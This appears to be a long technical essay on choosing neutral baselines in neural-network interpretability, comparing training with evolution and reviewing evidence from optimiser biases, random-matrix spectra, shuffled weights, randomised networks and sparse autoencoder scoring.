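Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, objected to analysing only finished networks in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. The essay compares training with evolution. She warned that some structures may be vestiges that mattered early in training and no longer do, like the human tailbone. Others may be side effects of training, which she compared to junk DNA, the large part of the genome that does not influence the body.

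In one of her examples, researchers have claimed that words closely linked in a sentence's grammar have similar representations in a language model, which suggests that the model groups words by grammar. But closely linked words, such as "football match", also tend to occur together, and this alone could make their representations similar.

In a later interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she described a case in which researchers had tested the supposed purpose. Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers stopped such neurons from forming during training, although it is natural to assume that the network needs them to recognise cats.

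These examples give good reason for suspicion, but they do not yet provide a baseline. Setting one requires knowing what besides usefulness shapes a network, and how much structure those processes produce.

### Mutation and gradient descent

An obvious objection to the comparison with evolution is that gradient descent seems to leave little room for neutral change. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection acts on them afterwards, whereas gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

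The biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, wrote natural selection and the common training algorithms in the same form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, which are the weights of a network or the average traits of a population. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, and M rescales the steps taken in response to it. The bias b covers systematic changes that this slope does not directly cause, and ξ is random noise that averages to zero. Frank calls the equation a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it is not evidence that the two processes behave alike just because both fit it. The equation does show that influences other than usefulness could enter through M, b and ξ.

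Training is noisy because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step. The variance of the error in this estimate is inversely proportional to batch size, much as genetic drift weakens when populations grow. Frank treats very large batches and very large populations as the equivalent cases in which one can ignore the noise.

Neutral DNA keeps changing because a mutation that has no effect on fitness can spread by drift. Plain gradient descent, by contrast, never moves a network's weights in a direction that makes no difference to the loss on any input, because the gradient in that direction is zero for every batch. Along that direction, the weights stay where the random initialisation put them. Drift in strictly neutral directions therefore can't explain new structure in a trained network. The structure may have lowered the loss, it may be a side effect of changes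 that did, or the training procedure may have added a bias of its own.

In a similar argument about brains, Kim (2022) objects in *Evolution as Explanation* that neuroscientists credit efficient neural codes to natural selection and overlook drift and mutation. Kim concedes that both kinds of explanation are unfalsifiable in general, since one can always imagine a goal that a feature serves or a history that led to it. A neutral baseline therefore has to predict how much of a structure would appear without the claimed function, as well as name a process that might have produced it.

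### Which processes push in one direction?

GC-biased gene conversion (gBGC) could resemble selection because it acted in the same direction for many generations. Do any of the processes that shape neural networks act this consistently? There seems to be no published comparison of gBGC with network training, so the correspondences below are suggestions, except those credited to Frank.

Initialisation is a poor match because it acts once, at random, although its effects can last. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) examines the few coordinates in a language model whose activations are far larger than the rest. In the paper's own small model, the largest was coordinate 207 with one random seed and 263 with another. Among three training runs of Pythia-410m, a public model, no two runs shared any of their three largest coordinates. This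 resembles drift, in that chance determines which of many equivalent outcomes occurs.

A transformer's architecture constrains its attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head divides its attention among the current token and those before it. In the standard design, a function called the softmax makes the shares add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. It usually attends to the first token, the only one available at every position. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, changed the softmax so that the shares could add up to less than one. The first token then received the most attention in 2% of cases, down from 53%, without any loss of performance. Heavy attention to the first token is therefore not evidence that this token carries important information.

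Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, does push in a consistent direction. In Frank's notation the update is

Δθ = η(∇U − λθ)

where ∇U is the slope of performance, η the step size and λ the strength of the decay. The term −ηλθ pulls every weight towards zero and belongs to b, because it does not depend on performance.

This pull makes weight matrices tend towards low rank, so their outputs vary in only a few independent directions. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) derived this tendency without assuming anything about the data. Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, proved that in one common type of network, sufficient training with weight decay leaves a weight matrix approximately of rank two. Since weight decay would have lowered the rank anyway, a low-rank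 matrix does not by itself show that the network has discovered a few factors underlying its task. But "independent of performance" refers only to performance on the training data. Engineers use weight decay because it often helps on new data, and Chen and colleagues connect the low rank with this benefit.

The inputs also shape a network's weights, whatever the task. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, so the networks could learn only which label went with which picture. The first-layer weights still came to vary most along the same directions as the data, or along directions that the data determined. For normally distributed inputs centred on zero, and initial weights with no preferred direction, they proved that the two sets of directions coincide on average.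 They also found close agreement with real photographs, whether the labels were random or correct. They explain the result for correct labels by arguing that a small patch of an image carries almost no information about what the image shows.

### Adam and word frequency

The closest counterpart to gBGC may be a bias in Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides the update by the square root of this average. Weights whose gradients are usually small therefore change more at each step than they would under plain gradient descent.

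Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, worked out what this does to token embeddings. At the end of its calculation, a language model has a vector h, and it scores each possible next token i by the product eᵢ·h, where eᵢ is the token's embedding. Let pᵢ be the probability it gives to token i. Plain gradient descent changes the embeddings as follows:

correct token: +η(1 − pᵢ)h
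every other token: −ηpᵢh

Because the probabilities add up to one, these changes add up to zero. Individual embeddings move, but their average stays put.

Under Adam the changes no longer cancel, because the running average is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs, and dividing by its square root enlarges the updates of rare tokens. For example, an invented vocabulary might have three tokens, with frequencies and predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the most common token is correct, the plain updates are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 times ηh. Dividing these coefficients by the square roots of the frequencies gives about +0.52, −0.55 and −0.32, which add up to −0.35.

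The average embedding moved a long way in the experiments, although one step does not determine where it ends up. The two researchers trained models of 125 million to 760 million parameters with both ordinary Adam and a version that used the same running average for every token. The average embedding was 63% to 82% as long as a typical embedding with ordinary Adam, and at most 3% as long with the modified version. The loss hardly changed, and with the most training data it was slightly lower with the modified version. The correlation between the embeddings and standard ratings of word similarity rose from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55.

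Adam's bias looks much like GC-biased gene conversion (gBGC). In both cases, the bias comes from the mechanism that makes the changes, and its strength depends on a local rate, which is word frequency for Adam and recombination for gBGC. The bias is also slightly harmful in both. The parallel is imperfect because gBGC would operate even without selection, whereas Adam only rescales gradients that come from the loss. Frank therefore places Adam's rescaling in the metric term M, not the bias term b.

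A network with random weights would show almost no such shift if its embeddings start out centred on zero. Comparing it with the trained network would correctly show that training produced the shift. Inferring from this that the shift is useful would repeat the mistake of a geneticist who rules out mutation bias and concludes that selection made the isochores. A neutral baseline for the shift therefore has to include the optimiser.

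### The dispute over outlier activations

It is harder to say whether the very large activations that McClendon and colleagues studied are by-products. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why these outliers line up with single coordinates. The layers of a transformer read from and write to the running sum of activations through matrices, so one could rotate the activation space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a network with the same outputs. Nothing in the design makes any one coordinate special, so a large feature ought to be spread over many coordinates.

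They measured the effect by kurtosis, which is 3 for values that follow a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. In an ordinary model of 200 million parameters, it was far above 3. They then trained a model in which every layer read and wrote the running sum through a different fixed rotation. This model performed just as well, and the kurtosis of its running sum was almost exactly 3. They concluded that the alignment was more a side effect than a necessity, and tentatively attributed it to Adam, which keeps separate averages for each weight and so depends on the choice of coordinates. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* illustrates this dependence. If one rotates a network's parameter space, trains the network, and undoes the rotation, plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same network as it would without the rotation, whereas Adam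 gives a different one.

Kaul and colleagues tested the optimiser's effect directly. In models of 130 million parameters, kurtosis was 140 with Adam and at most 5 with plain gradient descent, which needed much longer training. They then built a version of Adam that keeps its averages in rotated coordinates. It reduced kurtosis to 3.0 and barely changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error (26.8 against 26.6). *S2D* (2026) relies on evidence of this kind when it calls the size of the outliers a preventable artefact of the optimiser. But the new optimiser worked only alongside two changes to the architecture. Kurtosis was 323 with the ordinary softmax and 188 with the usual form of normalisation, so Adam cannot be the whole explanation.

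*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that the outliers help the network control the scale of its other activations. Transformers repeatedly divide each activation vector by its overall size, so one enormous coordinate makes all the others smaller. Removing this normalisation removes the outliers but makes the network worse or less stable. If the network has another way to rescale, the outliers shrink and performance is maintained or improves.

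These findings are compatible if different properties of the outliers have different causes. In a standard transformer, large values may well be useful for rescaling. Their concentration in single coordinates seems to come largely from Adam, and which coordinates they occupy is random. Their size depends partly on the weight decay, λ. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve it. The claim that the network learned the outliers is therefore too vague to have a single baseline.

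### Choosing a baseline

Researchers can create a baseline for a neural network by retraining it or scrambling its weights, whereas biologists cannot rerun mammalian evolution without recombination. The table lists the main options. Each removes something different, so comparing each one with the trained network supports a different claim.

| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What a difference supports |
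|---|---|---|
| Shuffled probe labels | Trained network, inputs and type of probe | The activations are related to the property |
| Randomised interpretability tool, such as random directions in place of fitted ones | Trained network and its activations | The fitted tool captures more than an arbitrary one would |
| Randomised network | Architecture, inputs and method of analysis | Training produced the structure |
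| Weights redrawn at random with each layer's trained mean and variance | The above, plus the scale of the trained weights | Training did more than change the scale of the weights |
| Shuffled weights | Every trained value in a layer, but not its position | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Trained embeddings with random later layers | Whatever the embeddings already contain | Training of the later layers added something |
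| Early checkpoint of the same network | Initialisation, architecture and data source | Later training produced the structure |
| Training on random labels | Architecture, optimiser and inputs | The structure depends on the real link between inputs and labels |
| Training on scrambled text | Architecture, optimiser and word frequencies | The structure depends on the order of words |
| Data statistics with no network | Counts from the training data | The network contains more than those counts |

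None of these comparisons can show that the network uses a structure, because showing that requires an intervention. Of the baselines that involve a network, only those that train a new one include the full effects of the optimiser and weight decay. The shift in token embeddings should therefore appear in a network trained on scrambled text, because scrambling preserves word frequencies, but not in a randomised network.

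Matching the scale of the weights can matter a great deal. Maennel and colleagues found that networks first trained on random labels often learned a later task faster, although with other settings the earlier training slowed later learning. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed up later learning, so the researchers shrank the weights back to their original overall size before the second task. Some of the advantage remained, so the arrangement of the weights must have contributed to it. A structure that formed on a meaningless task can therefore be useful later. Training on random labels is also not entirely free of function, because the network still has to memorise the labels.

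In The Gradient, Saphra recommends using early checkpoints, copies of a model saved early in training, as the baseline. Public collections of models such as Pythia and MultiBERTs include checkpoints from many points in training, so the check takes little work. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of short word sequences, and they pick up more complex patterns later. A structure that is already complete at the early stage probably did not form to support an ability that appears much later. Saphra also told Quanta Magazine that in one kind of language model, a certain internal structure formed just before the model rapidly improved at difficult points of grammar. This timing makes a connection plausible, though some other change could have caused both.

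### Testing against randomised networks

Randomised networks became a familiar control through work on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised the classifiers' weights and found that the maps could still look plausible. Probes raise a similar worry, because a flexible enough probe can score well by memorising. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang addressed this with control tasks, which randomise the labels instead of the network. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) cites the memorisation problem as its reason for not using probe accuracy as a standard of success.

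Probes often do well on randomised networks, because random connections can preserve a great deal of information about the input. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, for example, Frank (2025) connected 20 nodes at random, fed in a signal made of three overlapping waves, and never adjusted the connections. He then fitted a linear model to predict the signal a short time ahead from the values of the nodes. The model used only seven of the nodes and predicted well on data it had not been fitted to. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, uses models with random weights to show how much the architecture, the division of text into tokens and a fitted readout can achieve without training.

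*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a score, such as the accuracy of a probe on sentences it was not fitted to, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Create K randomised networks.
3. Repeat the entire analysis on each of them, including the fitting of a new probe.
4. Calculate p with the formula given earlier, from the number of null scores at least as high as the observed one.

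If the trained network were another draw from the same source, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. It would be the highest with probability 1/(K + 1), which is the smallest p the formula can give.

In an invented example, a probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a film review is positive or negative, and gets 70% of 1,000 reviews right. Half the reviews are positive, so random guessing would get about 50% right, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The probe is more than twelve standard deviations above that. The same analysis of 99 randomised networks averages 67% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and seven of them reach 70% or more. Then p = (1 + 7)/100 = 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The probe is 20 points better than random guessing but only 3 points better than the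 average randomised network, perhaps because words such as "awful" remain recognisable after passing through random layers.

If the randomised networks had varied less, with a standard deviation of half a point, probably none would have reached 70%, and p would be 0.01. This would be good evidence that training had added something, but the addition would still be about 3 points. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, so both need reporting.

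### Dead salmon results

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance.

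*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this effect with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the paper tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer's activations were correlated with the sentences' sentiment. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. According to the paper, the individual correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. That correction would not affect the probe's result, which may reflect real information about the words that passed through the random layers. Sparse autoencoders can also find seemingly meaningful features in random transformers.

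The paper then applied its test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. The first task was to classify the sentiment of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised versions. The gap between the trained and randomised versions grew in the later layers. BERT may still contain learned information about sentiment, because the probes used only the average of the activations over each sentence, which may hide much of what training added.

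For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, all layers again beat simple guessing, but only the middle layers significantly beat the randomised networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word can usually give the right answer. Random layers keep enough of each token's identity to allow this.

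In the last task, which resembles the city map used earlier to distinguish the four claims, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The baseline kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and after all the random layers it was still about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null distribution.

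The paper concludes that the model "eventually learns to encode space explicitly". The result shows that location is easier to read off from the trained layers than from random ones, but the gain is modest, and the test did not examine whether the model uses this information. The baseline also kept the trained embeddings, so it included their geographic information. Randomizing the embeddings too would presumably have lowered the baseline and increased the measured contribution of training. The paper's baseline is therefore appropriate for the claim that the later layers build a map, but not for the claim that training produced one.

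## Which patterns in the weights themselves exceed what noise and input data would produce?

Probes test activations, which depend on the inputs a researcher chooses, but researchers can also look for structure in the weights, which don't depend on those inputs. Part of the baseline for weights comes from exact mathematical results about large matrices of random numbers. Many studies treat any departure from those results as learned.

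### The spectrum of a random matrix

A layer's weight matrix W turns an input vector into an output vector, and it stretches some inputs more than others. A matrix with two rows and two columns turns a circle of inputs into an ellipse, and the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes are the matrix's singular values. A larger matrix has more singular values, and it equals the sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

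Each term takes the part of the input along a direction vₖ, multiplies it by the singular value σₖ, and adds the result to the output along a direction uₖ. The directions vₖ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the directions uₖ, so a researcher can delete one term without changing the others.

Now suppose W has n rows and p columns of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s, and p is no larger than n. Squaring the singular values and dividing by n gives the eigenvalues of WᵀW/n. The Marchenko–Pastur law, as *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) states it, places these eigenvalues in a band between

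s(1 − √(p/n))² and s(1 + √(p/n))²

For a matrix of 4,096 by 1,024, p/n is 1/4 and its square root is 1/2, so the band runs from 0.25s to 2.25s. The largest eigenvalue is nine times the smallest, so a purely random matrix stretches some inputs three times as much as others. This happens because any two columns of random numbers are slightly correlated by chance, and with 1,024 columns these correlations add up in some directions. A square matrix has a wider band, from 0 to 4s. *SETOL* (2025) explains that if the entries have some real correlations, a few large eigenvalues appear above the band and the rest of the spectrum keeps its shape.

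### What trained networks show

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used random matrices as a "zero information hypothesis". They trained an image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each. After training, most singular values of the second hidden layer still fitted a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve, but some were larger than any in the random starting matrix. The entries of most directions vₖ followed a bell curve, as they do in random vectors, and the exceptions were directions with the largest singular values. Larger image classifiers gave similar results. Much of a trained matrix may therefore be left over from initialisation.

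*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) extended this work to the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In all three, the query matrices, which help determine where attention heads attend, had many singular values above the band. The attention-output matrices, which carry the heads' results back to the running sum, had singular values much closer to the band.

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, think that a random band with a few outliers does not describe the best networks. They found a clear boundary between signal and noise only in smaller or older networks. State-of-the-art networks had heavy-tailed spectra, in which the density of eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as a power, λ^(−α), so large eigenvalues are far more common than in noise. Thamm and colleagues tested eight spectra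 and could reject a power law in six. The two groups disagree about the shape of the tail, but both find more large singular values than a random band would contain.

The spectrum is related to how well a network performs. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived a score that needs only the weights of the final layer. With its one adjustable setting at the best value, the score is a constant plus half the logarithm of

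arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues

so it measures how unequal the eigenvalues are. It predicted accuracy well across large image classifiers and language models. But their theory also implies an optimal heaviness, which they used to predict overfitting, so a heavier tail is not always better. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) even treats one kind of outlier, found in randomised layers, as a sign of overfitting. A spectrum can therefore be a good indicator of quality without any particular outlier doing a useful job.

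A matrix can also improve a network's accuracy while its spectrum stays inside the band expected from noise. Thamm and colleagues trained a version of their classifier so that its weights barely changed. The spectrum of the second hidden layer remained almost exactly that of a random matrix, yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary version. When they restored that layer's starting weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so the changes to this one matrix had added about eight percentage points. The difference between the trained and starting weights did show structure, but researchers can examine it only if they have the starting weights.

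### What happens when researchers remove components?

Staats and colleagues deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type. Deleting the largest tenth consistently caused a large increase in prediction error. This result is less informative than it looks, because the tenths contribute very different shares of the sum of squared singular values. Even in a square matrix of pure noise, the largest tenth accounts for about 31% of that sum and the smallest tenth for less than 0.1%. A fairer control would delete randomly chosen directions until the same share of the sum had been removed.

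Their results for small singular values are more convincing, because deleting these values changes a weight matrix least. In Pythia's feedforward layers, which process each token separately, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting a tenth from the middle of the spectrum. In BERT, deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task, here answering yes-no questions) made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. The fine-tuned network evidently uses components that *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) had proposed to filter out as noise in image classifiers.

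Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, counted outliers in 11 language models. When they set all 112,458 outliers in Mistral-7B to zero, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 81.4% to 25.6%. Guessing gives about 25%. Deleting the same number of below-threshold singular values from each matrix did much less damage, but they tested this on a different model, LLaMA-2-7B, whose score fell by 5 points on HellaSwag and by 13 on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

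The threshold in this study is too low. Dewage and colleagues estimated the noise level from the median squared singular value. For a square matrix, the standard formula with their estimate puts the upper edge of the noise band at twice that median. The true edge for pure noise is about six times the median, and about 31% of a random matrix's squared singular values exceed twice the median. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would therefore have nearly 1,300 "outliers", accounting for 72% of its sum of squares. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query matrices averaged 1,519 outliers and the value matrices 1,392, accounting for 88% and 79% of the sum of squares. Noise alone would thus produce most of these outliers. In Mistral-7B, the outliers were the largest third or so of all the singular values in the attention matrices, so it is unsurprising that the model collapsed without them.

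Another experiment by Dewage and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting just 7,013 singular values below the threshold, all from the value matrices, reduced the MMLU score from 66.0% to 25.4%, close to guessing. They accept that the components below the threshold are not purely noise.

### What the inputs alone would produce

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes weights that no data have touched. Training exposes the weights to data, and this alone can create outliers. Take a layer that computes y = Wx. For training example i, let δᵢ be the error vector, which records how the loss would change with each entry of y. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then δᵢxᵢᵀ. If plain gradient descent starts from W₀ with step size η, the trained matrix is

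W = W₀ − η Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over every example at every step. Each row of the change W − W₀ is therefore a weighted sum of input vectors. If no input has any component along some direction, the trained layer treats that direction exactly as it did at the start. For instance, the corner pixels in pictures of handwritten digits are nearly always black. If black is coded as zero, the weights attached to those pixels hardly change.

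The same formula shows how strongly the change in weights responds to a direction v of length one:

(W − W₀)v = −η Σ δᵢ(xᵢ·v)

Suppose the errors were random, with mean zero and no relation to the inputs xᵢ. Multiplying the change in weights by a vector v would then give a vector whose expected squared length is proportional to the sum of (xᵢ·v)², which measures how much the data vary along v (if their mean is zero). If the variance of the data were 100 times greater along one direction than along another, the change in weights would stretch the first about ten times as much. It would therefore have large singular values that line up with the main directions of the data, even though the errors contained no information about the task.

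Real errors depend on the inputs, so this calculation is a baseline and not a description of training. It is exact only for plain gradient descent, since Adam rescales each weight's update separately. In deeper layers, the inputs xᵢ are the activations of earlier layers, which training has already shaped.

Staats and colleagues also compared the directions vₖ with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. In one of BERT's feedforward matrices, the directions whose singular values fell outside the band had overlaps above 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best match for a random direction would be about 0.12. They concluded that the outliers contain learned features, but the calculation above implies that training on almost any task should produce such an overlap.

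It should also produce an overlap in every type of matrix, and in Pythia every type had one after the first 1,000 updates. Later, the attention-output matrix lost its overlap, while the overlap of the query, key and value matrices grew. The inputs alone do not explain this divergence, so it is better evidence of learning specific to each matrix's role, although the architecture could also have caused it.

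### Training on random labels

Researchers can test the input-based explanation by training a network on random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit such labels perfectly. The calculation predicts the alignment, described earlier, that Maennel and colleagues found between first-layer weights and the data under random labels.

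Maennel and colleagues also measured how much the weights varied along each direction. The weights varied more in directions where the data varied more, as expected from the calculation above, but their variation decreased again in the directions where the data varied most. The curve relating the two had a similar shape for random and correct labels. They suggest, without a formal argument, that directions with very large variation would mask the rest of the signal and that training compensates for this.

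They then created the same kind of structure without training. For a small classifier with three convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image), they calculated the main directions of each layer's inputs, used these as its starting weights, and then trained the network on correct labels. After 100 steps it classified 40% of test images correctly, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps the figures were 56% and 53%. The structure helps with the task, even though the task played no part in producing it. A researcher who found it in a finished network, and showed by intervention that the network used it, could easily conclude that it had formed because it was useful.

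The data may also account for some of the heavy tails. A popular hypothesis is that large datasets have heavy-tailed correlations, which the network picks up during training. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) agree that the data matter but argue that other causes must contribute, because different architectures trained on the same dataset do not develop similar tails. Their model adds biases from the network's structure and the training procedure, which, like the data, could produce heavy tails whether or not the tails are useful.

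### Shuffled weights and modules

A network might also contain modules, groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest. Modules would interest anyone who hopes to understand a network piece by piece. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for them with a neutral baseline:

1. Treat each neuron as a point, and each weight, without its sign, as the strength of a link between two points.
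2. Use a standard algorithm to divide the points into 12 clusters.
3. For each cluster, divide the weight of the links that leave it by the total weight of the links attached to its neurons. Add up the 12 results.
4. Shuffle the weights within each layer, repeat the analysis, and do this 50 times (100 times for the largest networks).

Dividing the total by 12 gives roughly the share of connection weight that leaves its cluster, so a lower share means a more modular network. The table shows some of the results. All the networks except those in the last two rows had been pruned, which means the smallest 90% of their weights were set to zero. Dropout training switches off random neurons at each step.

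| Network and training data | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with an L1 penalty on weights | 83.9% | 22.7% | 0 of 5 |
| Fully connected, random images it could not learn | 77.8% | 77.7% | 0 of 10 |
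| Fully connected, random images it memorised | 72.9% | 76.3% | 10 of 10 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 87.2% | 83.6% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% | 1 of 1 |

The networks trained with dropout averaged 23 standard deviations below their shuffles, yet about 70% of the connection weight still left its cluster. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. After pruning, the small convolutional networks were less modular than their shuffles.

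The most informative experiments used random images with random labels. A network trained on 60,000 of these images learned nothing and became no more modular than shuffled copies of itself, so gradient updates and pruning do not create modules by themselves. When trained to memorise only 3,000 images, the networks without dropout all succeeded and became modular. Their advantage over the shuffled copies was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for handwritten digits. Modularity therefore depends on learning something, but the task does not need to have meaningful parts.

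Filan and colleagues also tried a task with separate parts, which was to add two digits shown side by side and give the last digit of the sum. The trained networks beat their shuffled versions by six points, compared with one point when the two digits were always the same and the answer was that digit. With pictures of clothing in place of digits, the advantages were 3.4 and 2.9 points respectively, so the evidence that modules reflect separate sub-tasks is mixed.

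Shuffling destroys function, but it also removes the alignment between weights and data and evens out differences between neurons. For example, it mixes weights from the black corner pixels with those from the centre of the picture. It also scatters the zeros that pruning created. To isolate this last effect, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights, which kept the pattern of connections. The resulting networks were more modular than fully shuffled ones but less modular than the trained ones, so the pattern of zeros explains part of the result.

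An L1 penalty pushes many weights towards zero, which can make the shuffled network an odd baseline. Shuffling the few remaining large weights probably splits the network into nearly separate pieces, which then count as very good modules. A stricter shuffle could keep each neuron's total connection weight fixed.

### Do many networks share one weight subspace?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. After analysing more than 1,200 models, they concluded that networks with the same architecture converge to the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of their task, data or starting weights. Their method stacks the corresponding weight matrices of many models, finds the directions along which the matrices vary most, and rebuilds each model from the top few. They rebuilt five image classifiers from 16 directions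 per layer found in about 500 others, and the five classifiers' average accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%.

The paper's plots include a baseline curve for models whose directions are independent of one another. The real models differ greatly from that curve, but it is a zero-effect baseline, and few people would expect independence in networks with a common architecture or origin. In a second comparison, models rebuilt from the directions that the method had discarded performed far worse. They were bound to, because the method keeps the directions with the most variation.

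Many of the models also started from the same weights, including 50 fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B. The method subtracts an average for each feature, not the average matrix of all the models, so most of the structure of those starting weights remains in the data. These models would share a subspace even if the changes from fine-tuning had nothing in common.

Another 500 items are adapters for Mistral-7B, small add-ons that fine-tune a model while its own weights stay frozen. An adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen matrix. The gradient for A is Bᵀδxᵀ, so under plain gradient descent the rows of A also change only by sums of input vectors. These inputs are activations of one frozen model and will tend to have the same main directions whatever the task, so we would expect the adapters to share some directions.

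Networks trained from independent starting points provide better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues analysed nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained from scratch on a different dataset. When rebuilt from a shared subspace, the classifiers averaged 77.9% accuracy on tasks that were not used to find the subspace, compared with 81.0% for the originals. A shared starting point cannot explain this, but statistics common to photographs might, at least in the early layers. The result also depends on how many directions the subspace has, because a subspace with enough directions could hold any weights.

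Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the architecture and gradient descent's preference for smooth solutions contribute to the shared subspace, but they leave separating the causes to future work. One experiment that could help would apply their method to networks trained from separate random starts on random labels. If these networks could be rebuilt from the subspace found in ordinary networks as accurately as ordinary networks can, the subspace would reflect the architecture, the optimiser and the images rather than what the networks had learned about their tasks.

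## Do sparse autoencoder features survive comparison with random baselines?

Many of the latents, or dictionary directions, that researchers have found in language models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to represent recognisable things, such as DNA sequences or legal terms. But an SAE returns a dictionary for any set of activations, so a recognisable latent could come from the network's training, from regularities in the text, or from the SAE itself. Researchers have tried to separate these sources by training SAEs on networks with random weights, or by keeping the trained network and randomising part of the SAE.

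### How researchers score an SAE

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. The simplest is explained variance, which is R² applied to the SAE's approximation ĥ of the activation h:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation and a perfect SAE scores 1.

Automatic explanation measures whether a short description can capture when a latent is active. A language model reads passages that activate the latent strongly and writes the description. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which of several new passages activate the latent. In a variant called fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the judge predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. Researchers report either the judge's accuracy or the AUROC, which is the chance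 that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept. To test for sentiment in film reviews, the researcher picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative reviews, then fits a linear probe to those latents alone. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single latent tracks the concept closely.

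Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes the model's answers in the intended way. In a benchmark called RAVEL, a researcher might copy some latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the intended attribute and for preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every attribute unchanged.

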